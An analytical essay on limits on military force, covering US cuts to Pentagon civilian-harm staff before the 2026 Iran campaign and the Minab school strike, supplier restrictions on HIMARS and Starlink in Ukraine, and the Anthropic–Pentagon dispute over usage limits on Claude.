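Margalit and Walzer answered that an attacking army never controls the ground it is attacking, because if it did, it would not need to attack. Warnings were not enough either. In Vietnam, American forces told civilians to leave areas before declaring them "free fire zones", but some stayed because they were old or sick, or had nowhere to go. An army that wants to know whether a house is empty will probably have to put somebody at risk to find out.

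Kasher and Yadlin (2016) returned to the dispute in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, asking why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a terrorist's neighbour who chose not to leave. They also distinguished Gaza from Afghanistan, where foreign troops had come to protect the population and so owed it more. In *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, Walzer (2016) pointed out that they accepted the principle of proportionality. If the safest way to attack a building would kill too many civilians, soldiers must find a more dangerous way or leave the building alone. Accepting this principle therefore means accepting that soldiers must sometimes take extra risks for civilians.

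This is a strong reply, and Kasher and Yadlin can avoid it only by weakening proportionality. But it does not settle how much risk soldiers must accept. Walzer says only "some risk", and thinks it would be presumptuous for a philosopher in an office to be more precise. McChrystal and Petraeus could both have agreed with him, and so could the Rangers who asked headquarters for a missile and were refused, since they had already taken a great deal of risk before asking.

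Scott Sagan, in his introduction to *The Changing Rules of War* (2017), argues that if soldiers must accept some danger to protect civilians, the society that sent them should also accept some risk of a longer war, or even of defeat. His survey with Valentino suggests that most Americans would approve of a president who refused to take that risk.

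## Weakening limits by removing the staff who maintain them

A government that wants looser limits on force can leave every rule in place and remove the staff who make the rules work. A strike rule depends on the facts that analysts supply. If they stop updating the no-strike list, a school that opened last year will be missing from it, and the rule will not block a strike on the school.

Cutting the staff who maintain limits can do more damage than formally loosening the limits. The law of war restricts how far a commander may move approval to a lower rank or raise the casualty cut-off. It can't contain the effects of staff cuts in the same way, because a force with bad information will sometimes hit things the law forbids it to attack, even if nobody intends to.

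The United States made cuts of this kind in 2025, about a year before it went to war with Iran.

### What the Pentagon built in 2022 and 2023

In August 2021 a US missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. The following January Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, ordered a plan to reduce civilian deaths. *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (Myers, 2023) also traces the plan to reviews of a 2019 strike at Baghouz in Syria and of the battle for Raqqa. Both reviews found that the Pentagon had no codified policy on preventing civilian harm or dealing with it afterwards.

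The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, released in August 2022, listed 133 actions for the department to complete by the end of September 2025. Congress separately passed laws requiring a policy on civilian casualties and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to support commands with training and analysis. The department's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), an instruction that took effect that December, made the plan standing policy.

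The instruction contained few prohibitions. It encouraged commanders to consider alternatives to a lawful attack that might harm civilians, and to set stricter standards for identifying targets than the law requires, but only "as they deem appropriate". Most of it dealt with who would collect information about civilians and how commanders would use it.

Suppose an intelligence agency lists a building as an enemy headquarters. The new machinery would have worked roughly as follows:

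1. A civilian environment team tells the commander who lives and works nearby.
2. Targeting staff check the building's location and its current function against the command's standard of certainty.
3. They look for it on the no-strike list, to which aid groups and other government departments can propose additions.
4. Analysts estimate what the weapon would do to civilians. Michigan Public (2026) reports that civilian-protection teams sometimes suggested a smaller or more precise one.
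5. A red team, whose job is to challenge the plan, looks for signs that colleagues have mistaken the target.
6. If reports of civilian deaths follow the strike, an assessment cell decides whether it "more likely than not" caused them, and records the result in a database.

Commanders kept the final decision throughout. The last step let planners apply lessons from earlier mistakes to future strikes. ProPublica describes how Admiral Frank Bradley, who then led the Joint Special Operations Command, ordered reviews of errant strikes and used the findings to require changes.

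The programme was still incomplete when President Trump returned to office, and nobody had tried the full system in a major war. CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in war, found that the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the programme's 166 posts. But the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and only partly completed the other four. The steering committee had taken until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for each action, and some of its assignments were vague, such as "combatant commands".

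### Cuts without a repeal

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed closing the protection centre or shrinking it drastically. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the instruction. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that required the centre. The inspector general found that, as of April 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had not announced a decision on either proposal.

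The armed forces mostly acted as if he had. An official at one command said the command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. An official at another command didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. The Army stopped paying for the database and for instructors who trained red teams.

*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports the centre's staff numbers from an unreleased Pentagon document. The Miami Herald's *A Top U.S. Commander Dismisses Reports of Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) describes the Senate testimony in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, gave the figures for his own team.

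| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Protection centre | 40 staff in January 2025 | 9 by the end of 2025 |
| CENTCOM's civilian-harm team | 10 | 1 |
| Whole programme | about 200 people | about 90% gone, according to former staff |
| Steering committee | 7 meetings between December 2022 and December 2024 | no meetings by September 2025 |
| Database | on track for first use in October 2025 | no funding |

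The fall from ten to one at CENTCOM probably overstates the loss of expertise. Cooper said most of the officers had moved to other jobs in the command and still helped prevent civilian deaths, though he did not make clear how. ProPublica reports that CENTCOM refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

About a month after taking office, Hegseth also dismissed the military's top lawyers, whom he has described as "roadblocks". Human Rights Watch (2026) says he replaced the judge advocates general of the Army, Navy and Air Force without publicly citing misconduct. These officers led their services' legal branches and did not approve individual strikes, so their removal is more likely to have affected strikes indirectly, by making junior lawyers less willing to object.

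While the protection centre was losing most of its staff, it was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. The assistant could be useful, since much of the work is comparing reports of deaths with records of strikes. But it needs good records to search, and the Pentagon had just scrapped the database meant to hold them. Somebody also has to check its conclusions, and Turse's sources say the nine remaining staff cannot investigate major incidents at all.

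### Hegseth's case against "stupid rules of engagement"

Hegseth served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an infantry officer in the National Guard. On 30 September 2025, he told hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that the United States would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement", according to a transcript published by Air & Space Forces Magazine. He promised "common sense, maximum lethality, and authority for warfighters" in place of "politically correct and overbearing" rules, and said that was all he had wanted as a platoon leader.

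Most of his argument concerned incentives, and he did not name a rule he wanted to abolish. Officers who worry about their records, he said, "execute not to lose instead of to win". He therefore promised to overhaul the inspector general process, to stop honest mistakes from following officers throughout their careers, and to cut mandatory training. He also praised the 1991 Gulf War as a limited mission with overwhelming force and a clear end, and said veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan wanted no more nation building.

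Hegseth repeated the phrase about stupid rules at his March 2026 briefing, two days after the bombing of Iran began, and suggested that such rules got in the way of fighting to win.

He is right that fear of blame can make officers too cautious, as it sometimes did under McChrystal's directive. Critics of the civilian-harm programme similarly told ProPublica that the law of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to act quickly.

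But this is a poor argument for removing analysts. A commander who fears hitting a family can approve a strike sooner if someone reliable has confirmed that the house is empty. General Petraeus dealt with excessive caution by forbidding subordinates to add their own restrictions, but kept the requirement to check for civilians.

A Just Security article responded to the Quantico speech by arguing that Hegseth saw the rules as a junior officer does, as a card that lists permissions and prohibitions without explaining them. Military lawyers help draft the longer rules behind the card. The article quotes Geoffrey Corn, a former Army lawyer, who treats respect for the law of war as perhaps the main test of whether an operation is legitimate. It also quotes Jim Mattis, who loosened the strike rules in Afghanistan in 2017 but wrote a year later that "discipline is a competitive edge".

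Human Rights Watch was more concerned with what Hegseth had already done than with the phrase. Its reply to the March briefing listed the lawyers' dismissal, the abolition of the civilian environment teams and a new defence strategy that omitted civilian protection. The organization said it would try to assess whether these changes had unlawfully increased the danger to civilians, but it did not claim that they had broken the law.

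Hegseth told the officers at Quantico that "personnel is policy" to explain why he had fired senior commanders. The phrase also describes how he weakened the civilian-harm programme. When the Iran war began, the Pentagon had not repealed the December 2023 instruction, but it no longer had many of the people needed to carry it out.

### The Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire took effect in early April, though Turse reported renewed US attacks in July. By mid-May, US forces had carried out more than 13,600 strikes. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, which collects reports through a network inside Iran, had counted at least 1,700 civilian deaths. That figure covers the whole war, so it can't be used to calculate civilian deaths per American strike.

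On 14 May Cooper told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he knew of only one incident in which US forces might have killed civilians, the strike on a school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars had recorded at least 300 incidents in Iran, and The New York Times had verified damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked about these findings, Cooper replied, "There's no way we can corroborate that." He conceded that his staff had not investigated any of the incidents the newspaper and human rights groups had documented.

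Some of the 300 incidents may have been Israeli strikes, and others may have been reported in error. But the 2023 instruction requires commands to begin an assessment promptly when they receive information that US operations may have killed civilians. A CENTCOM spokesman said other preliminary reviews would take place but gave no details.

Reason's *The U.S. Government's Shifting Excuses for Bombing a School in Iran* (2026) describes two other cases that deserved an assessment. Two hours after the Minab strike, a missile killed 21 people at a gym in Lamerd where a girls' volleyball team was practising. CENTCOM blamed an Iranian cruise missile, but Reason says video and physical evidence show it was an American Precision Strike Missile. On 2 April US forces bombed an unfinished motorway bridge outside Tehran and killed 13 people at a family picnic nearby.

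Staff shortages could explain the lack of assessments. Officials told The New York Times that CENTCOM had passed some investigations to a very small staff at the Pentagon. But Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, said CENTCOM still had "the team and the infrastructure" to investigate. If she is right, its leaders chose not to. In either case, the Pentagon cannot learn much from 13,600 strikes if it examines the results of only one. After the US loosened its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, critics could at least compare American and UN figures for civilian deaths, whereas in Iran the American figure covered a single incident whose cause was still under investigation.

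The effect of the staff cuts on the number of civilian deaths in the campaign also cannot be isolated. ProPublica reports that the administration had lowered the level at which officers could authorise lethal force and widened the categories of target, so it had loosened the formal rules too. The scale and location of the bombing also affected the death toll.

### What investigators have found about Minab

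A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day of the war. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Iranian officials later gave a total of 175. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

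The school building had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to show that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Workers had also removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the school belonged to a network of more than 30 schools for families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions, but that did not make the pupils or their school a lawful target.

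President Trump initially said Iran was responsible, but by 11 March a US military inquiry had preliminarily found that American forces hit the school by mistake while attacking the base. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had given CENTCOM a code that still labelled the building as military. Investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated information had got through.

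Later press reports gave two possible answers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, says an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the targeting staff missed the analyst's note, and the computer systems that held the relevant information were not connected. In July three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly warned users to recheck old intelligence, and that military officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the sources believed this had directly contributed to the strike.

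Both accounts could be true, but they rest on unnamed sources, and the official findings were still secret in mid-July. The Pentagon had assigned its inquiry to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted a first version of the report in April. Lawmakers told CNN that CENTCOM had held it since then, according to a CNN article republished by the Egypt Independent (2026).

No loosened rule is known to have permitted the strike. The law of war forbids an attack on a working school that has no military use, so even the most permissive lawful rules would have prohibited it. The law also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to do so.

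No one has established that AI caused the error, either. US forces used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and recommends targets and weapons, throughout the campaign. The Decoder reports that it included Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But Amnesty International USA notes that the public has no information about whether AI played a part in the decision to attack the school. Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know either.

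An AI system that received the wrong code could have worked as designed and still recommended the school as a target, faster than a human analyst would have. A person working from the same file could have made the same mistake. Better software might even have prevented it by linking the analyst's note to the target.

The staff cuts are a more plausible contributing cause. The civilian-harm programme was designed to catch this kind of error. It required checks on how buildings were being used and encouraged red teams to look for misidentified targets. Former staff told ProPublica that they would have started mapping civilian sites and updating the no-strike list months before the war. A former Pentagon official told the Daily Herald that the strike was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

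The cuts removed people who could have caught the mistake, but the published evidence does not show that they would have. The military label was already out of date while the programme was growing, and nobody had corrected it by the time the cuts began. It is not publicly known whether the school was on the no-strike list. Even a full team at CENTCOM might have missed one building among thousands of targets, particularly if it relied on the Defense Intelligence Agency for the basic facts. If officials did ignore warnings on their screens, they might have ignored a human adviser too.

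### What Congress has done

Congress had already made it illegal for the Pentagon to abolish the programme outright. One law requires a centre for civilian protection, and another requires a policy on civilian casualties that meets detailed criteria. Both laws were still in force in May 2026, when the inspector general warned that the department might not be following its own policy. The under secretary for policy partly agreed with the report but rejected its recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law.

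Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told an Army leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm," according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. In the Senate, Mark Kelly asked Cooper whether he would bring back some of the civilian-harm staff if the Minab inquiry found a targeting error. Cooper called the question hypothetical. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

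The law protects the centre's existence better than its work. Wes Bryant, who led its civilian-harm assessments until the Pentagon forced him out, told Turse that the department kept a remnant of the centre mostly so it could claim to be following the law. Bryant has an obvious grievance, but nine people without access to the most serious cases cannot do what Congress intended. The Intercept (2026) reported that he also called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" for understating the damage.

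Rebuilding the programme would be slow even if Congress forced the Pentagon to fund it. A defence secretary can restore a written rule in an afternoon, but the department took about two years to fill the programme's posts the first time, and many of the people it trained have left.

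## Technical limits on weapons and services supplied to Ukraine

Since 2022 Ukraine has been fighting Russia with equipment that its foreign suppliers can restrict. The US government limited the rocket launchers it supplied, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, limited the internet service that connects Ukrainian drones to their pilots. Ukrainians who wanted these limits lifted had to persuade a foreign government or company, whereas soldiers serving in Afghanistan who wanted a rule dropped could complain to their own generals and politicians.

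These limits also differed in purpose from McChrystal's directive. The directive was meant to protect civilians near a target, whereas Washington mainly wanted to avoid a war with Russia, and SpaceX said it did not want a civilian network used as part of a weapon.

### The HIMARS launchers

In June 2022 the United States began sending Ukraine the High Mobility Artillery Rocket System (HIMARS), a truck-mounted launcher. It can fire guided rockets with a range of about 80 km, or the Army Tactical Missile System (ATACMS), a missile that can reach about 300 km. Washington supplied the rockets but refused to supply the missiles.

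That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had also altered the launchers before delivery so they could not fire the missiles. The Hill's *US secretly modified HIMARS for Ukraine* says 20 launchers had been delivered by then, and Task & Purpose's *US reportedly made sure HIMARS given to Ukraine couldn’t fire long-range missiles* says all of them were altered. TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles* says the change blocked every version of the missile. All this coverage relies on the Journal's unnamed officials, who gave few public details, so it is hard to say whether the change was a hardware block or a locked software setting.

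The officials cited the risk of escalation. The United States held that Ukraine should use American weapons only on targets inside Ukraine, and a longer-range missile could reach well into Russia. In September 2022 Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, had said that supplying such missiles would cross a "red line" and make the United States a party to the conflict.

Ukraine had no ATACMS to fire, but DW points out that the modification would have worked even if Ukraine had bought the missiles from another supplier. It therefore guarded against Washington losing control of the supply. While the modification was secret, it could reassure Moscow only if someone told the Russians about it. The analyst Gustav Gressel told DW that the United States could reverse the change.

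Washington changed its policy in stages. It sent Ukraine some ATACMS in the autumn of 2023, and Ukraine first fired them that October, at airfields in occupied territory. Ukraine must therefore have had launchers that could fire them by then, about sixteen months after the first HIMARS arrived. It is unclear when the United States undid the modification, or whether Ukraine fired the first missiles from launchers that European countries had supplied.

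The United States still did not allow Ukraine to fire ATACMS into Russia, but this was now an ordinary condition on use rather than an engineered limit. Ukraine could have broken the condition, at the risk of losing further supplies. It lasted another year. *US allows Ukraine to fire deeper into Russia ahead of Kursk battle* (Robertson, 2024) reported in November 2024 that the White House had dropped it, and called this the latest of several reversals over which weapons to send and how freely Ukraine could use them. *Ukraine fires US-made longer-range missiles into Russia for first time* (Arhirova and Novikov, 2024) reported that Ukraine fired the missiles into Russia within days, while President Putin formally lowered Russia's threshold for using nuclear weapons.

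Russia did not go on to use one. That is some evidence that Washington had been too cautious in 2022, but it is not conclusive, because moving slowly may itself have reduced the danger. By August 2026 the State Department had published papers on a possible transfer of 70 ATACMS and 12 launchers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ATACMS для України* (2026).

### Starlink's boundaries and the steps of 2023

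SpaceX turned on Starlink, its satellite internet service, over Ukraine in the first days of the invasion, and it became the Ukrainian army's main means of communication. Units also began to fly drones with it because it resists jamming.

SpaceX controls where Starlink works. The service does not operate inside Russia, and Musk wrote on X in September 2023 that he had refused a request to extend it to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Fortune (2023) reported that he was disabling the service for any strikes on Russian soil because he feared it could help start a third world war. The US government had the same worry about ATACMS, but with Starlink the head of a company decided how much risk of war with Russia to accept.

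SpaceX also tried to limit what Ukraine used Starlink for. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the service was "never meant to be weaponized". KSL's *SpaceX admits limiting internet access for Ukraine's military*, a Reuters report, quotes her as saying that Ukrainians had used it in ways that were "unintentional and not part of any agreement". She told reporters she was referring to its use to control drones. According to TechSpot, she said only this about the company's countermeasures: "There are things that we can do, and have done".

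Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, replied that companies had to decide whether they were on the side of Ukraine and its right to freedom. Fortune (2023) described the wider Ukrainian reaction as puzzlement and some anger. Shotwell had objected partly on contractual grounds, which Ukraine was in a weak position to dispute. SpaceX had already pressed the US government to pay more of the service's cost, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, assumes that Washington agreed to pay at least some of it.

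SpaceX does not seem to have announced an end to the 2023 measures, but they did not stop the practice for long. By October 2026 Starlink terminals were vital for guiding Ukraine's longer-range drone strikes in occupied territory, according to another Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). That month Musk complained that Ukraine had been using the civilian service "to kill people", and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole" the week before. If so, the loophole was still open more than three and a half years after Shotwell said the company had acted. Either the original steps were narrower than she implied or SpaceX stopped enforcing them.

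The Starlink boundary at the Russian border has lasted much better, but it matters less than it did because the drones that hit Russian oil refineries do not rely on Starlink.

### The speed cap of October 2026

Ukrainian forces also use Starshield, a military version of Starlink that the US government operates. Overnight on 13 October 2026 the connection began to fail on anything moving faster than about 160 km/h. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said the armed forces had received no warning and that several missions were disrupted. One corps in the south-east reported losing contact for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110–120 km/h, and cancelled some flights. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* reported that the connection was working again at lower speeds within two days, but that the formal limit remained.

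Nobody admitted to ordering it:

- Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, as The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports.
- A senior US official denied that the president had made any such request, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the government had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions.
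- Musk said the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limits on it were up to the military and ultimately the president.
- The Telegraph reported that Musk had started the restrictions himself.

Zelensky said the US government gave the instruction and SpaceX carried it out. This account fits the Reuters report and Musk's description of who controls Starshield better than the alternatives do, but most of the evidence still comes from unnamed officials.

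The motive is just as uncertain. President Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, because diesel prices were high before the US midterm elections. If someone in Washington imposed the cap for this reason, it was meant to punish Ukraine rather than prevent the attacks, since the refinery drones used other communications.

Musk gave a different reason for restricting the civilian service. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, quotes him as saying that the service's terms allow only "civilian or defensive use". The terms on Starlink's website are stricter, stating that the product is not intended for use in "offensive or defensive weaponry". The Associated Press' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials disputed that they had broken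 the terms.

This time Ukraine had support in Congress, where nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. One was Susan Collins of Maine, who had also taken up the complaints about McChrystal's directive. On 24 October Zelensky announced that both services were back to their earlier speeds, and thanked members of Congress, the media, the State Department and Trump.

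On 12 November Zelensky said the 161 km/h limit had been back for several days along the whole front line and in occupied areas, according to Reuters' *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences* (2026). SpaceX told Ukraine that there were no restrictions and blamed a technical issue, but Zelensky did not believe it. The Financial Times reported that senior Ukrainian officials suspected the United States of pressuring Kyiv during talks with Russia in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. Zelensky told Bloomberg that the cap was still in place as of 24 November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense* (2026).

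### What the cap did to air defence

Ukraine uses Starshield to attack Russian supply lines and ammunition depots up to 200 km behind the front. It also uses Starshield to fly interceptor drones into the jet-powered drones that Russia sends against power stations and cities. The interceptors need to fly faster than 160 km/h to catch the Russian drones, but above that speed they lose contact with their operators.

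*The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports the Ukrainian prime minister's estimate that Russia would launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August. Zelensky said the drones were getting through to electrical substations because of the cap. Zelensky had reason to stress the harm, but others gave similar accounts. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, expected the cap to put much more strain on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said the October restrictions had affected military operations only briefly and had done more harm to civilians.

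No published figures show how many drones got through because of the cap. Russian launches were rising so fast that drones would probably have hit more substations even without the cap.

The speed cap still shows how crude an engineered limit can be. A terminal's speed is easy to measure, but it does not show whether the drone carrying it is about to strike a fuel depot or intercept another drone heading for a block of flats. A written order could have forbidden the strike and allowed the interception. If SpaceX or the US government wanted to restrain Ukrainian attacks, they chose a measure that also weakened a defence against attacks on civilians.

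### Who bore the cost and who held control

| Limit | Who set it | Who bore the cost | Who could change it | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIMARS modification | US government | Ukrainian forces | US government | June 2022 to about October 2023 | Washington decided to supply the missiles; the date of any reversal is unclear |
| No Starlink inside Russia | SpaceX | Ukrainian forces | SpaceX | Still in place in October 2026 | Has not ended, but Ukraine hits refineries without Starlink |
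| Steps against drone control | SpaceX | Ukrainian drone crews | SpaceX | From February 2023 or earlier; end unknown | Lost its effect in practice |
| Starshield cap, October 2026 | Disputed | Drone crews, and civilians under air attack | US government and SpaceX | About 11 days | Somebody lifted it, without taking responsibility |
| Starshield cap, November 2026 | Disputed; SpaceX denies there is one | The same | The same | About two weeks by 24 November | Still in place then, according to Zelensky |

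Ukrainians suffered nearly all the direct harm in each case but controlled none of the limits. Their losses alone did not loosen those limits. The United States supplied ATACMS, and later allowed Ukraine to fire them into Russia, when its own view of the risks changed. Ukraine's requests surely helped to change that view, but Ukraine had been making them since 2022.

This separation did not always make a limit last longer. The HIMARS modification held for about sixteen months, not much longer than the thirteen months between McChrystal's directive and the one Petraeus replaced it with, and the October cap lasted less than two weeks. In Mosul, Townsend loosened his approval rules even though the soldiers dying were Iraqis, because he needed them to win. A commander or government that shares the aim of the force under fire has a reason to respond to that force's losses, even if its own soldiers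 are safe.

The party that controls a limit can also tighten it in the middle of a war if its aims diverge from the user's. In October 2026, Ukraine found its drones restricted overnight while it was under heavier attack and Washington wanted it to stop bombing refineries and make peace. If the restrictions were deliberate, they show that outside control can keep a limit in place despite pressure from the front, but also that the controlling party can use the limit for purposes unrelated to the stated reason for it.

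It also mattered that nobody would take responsibility. McChrystal's critics knew whom to blame, but Zelensky had to appeal to both SpaceX and the US government, and each could refer him to the other.

These cases come from one war, and two suppliers controlled all the limits. They are evidence that an engineered limit can stay in place despite complaints from soldiers who have no power to remove it, but not that it would do so in an army that owns the equipment, employs the engineers and is taking the casualties itself.

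## The dispute over limits in AI models sold to the Pentagon

Ukraine could do little more than plead with the suppliers that restricted its equipment, but the US government had much stronger ways to put pressure on an American company that restricted how the armed forces could use its AI model. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use and responded by declaring Anthropic a risk to national security. The two sides were still in court in late November 2026.

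### From the 2025 contracts to the ultimatum

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, describes the dispute. Neither side contested most of her account.

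Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have minded at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both exclusions were in force.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

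Hegseth then extended the demand to every supplier in a 9 January strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. He required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and to build its systems so that components could be swapped quickly. He told officials to approach risks "as if we were at war", seven weeks before the war with Iran began.

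On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

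Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's latest contract language "made virtually no progress" on either of the two uses (Fortune, 2026). In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also pointed out that Hegseth's threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

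At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The next day, the United States began bombing Iran, reportedly with Claude still running in its Maven targeting software.

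Negotiations continued on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei that day about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Who should decide

The Pentagon objected more to who had set the limits than to what they forbade. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The restrictive rules that McChrystal and Petraeus imposed in Afghanistan came from a chain of command that ends with an elected president. Voters can remove a president who sets bad rules, and Congress can question his generals, but neither can remove the head of a private company. If the armed forces come to depend on a few AI models, the suppliers' terms of service could in effect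 become national military policy that no public body has approved.

Michael also had a practical objection. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably offered this to make its limits more flexible, but a commander under missile attack doesn't have time to call a company for approval. The trainers who radioed for artillery at Ganjgal faced a similar problem.

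Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, a company that won't sell its product for two purposes isn't vetoing anything, because the customer can buy elsewhere. This is a good answer as long as another supplier sells a comparable model without those limits. If every leading supplier kept the same two limits, the Pentagon's complaint about a veto would be much stronger.

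Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exclusions. On weapons, Amodei argued that current AI systems "are simply not reliable enough", and that using them in fully autonomous weapons would endanger American troops as well as civilians. A supplier is well placed to judge this because it has studied how its own model fails. But the Pentagon could reply that it tests weapons before using them and will not use one that tests badly. Amodei's argument also holds only until AI systems become reliable enough. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

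The other reason is that these weapons would replace soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons can't be relied on for the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day, and such refusals are part of that judgment. A government that wants to fire on its own citizens, for example, needs many soldiers to obey, and some of them may not. A weapon that always follows orders removes this obstacle, and making the weapon more reliable would make the problem worse. A developer could train a model to refuse unlawful orders, but then the armed forces would have to trust the developer's training, which the Pentagon said it couldn't do.

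On surveillance, Anthropic objected to what the law allows. Amodei noted that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into detailed pictures of people's lives, across the whole population at once. "Any lawful use" would permit this until Congress or the courts decided otherwise. This is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, because it explains why the legal minimum might be a poor guide, but it is also the part least connected to fighting a war.

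### The argument about rivals

Officials rarely argued that a force can't accept limits its enemies ignore. Hegseth's January memo comes closest. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that a model might do something its makers and users did not intend. But Hegseth was warning about falling behind, and did not argue that China or Russia would fight without limits. His warning would apply equally to a rival that used AI scrupulously.

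When he and Trump announced the ban in February, they wrote about the president's authority, the company's arrogance and the safety of American troops, and neither mentioned a foreign rival. The passages Lin quotes from Michael's memo justifying the designation are about whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. In these documents, the argument about rivals was therefore a minor part of the case for unrestricted use, though it helped to justify the hurry.

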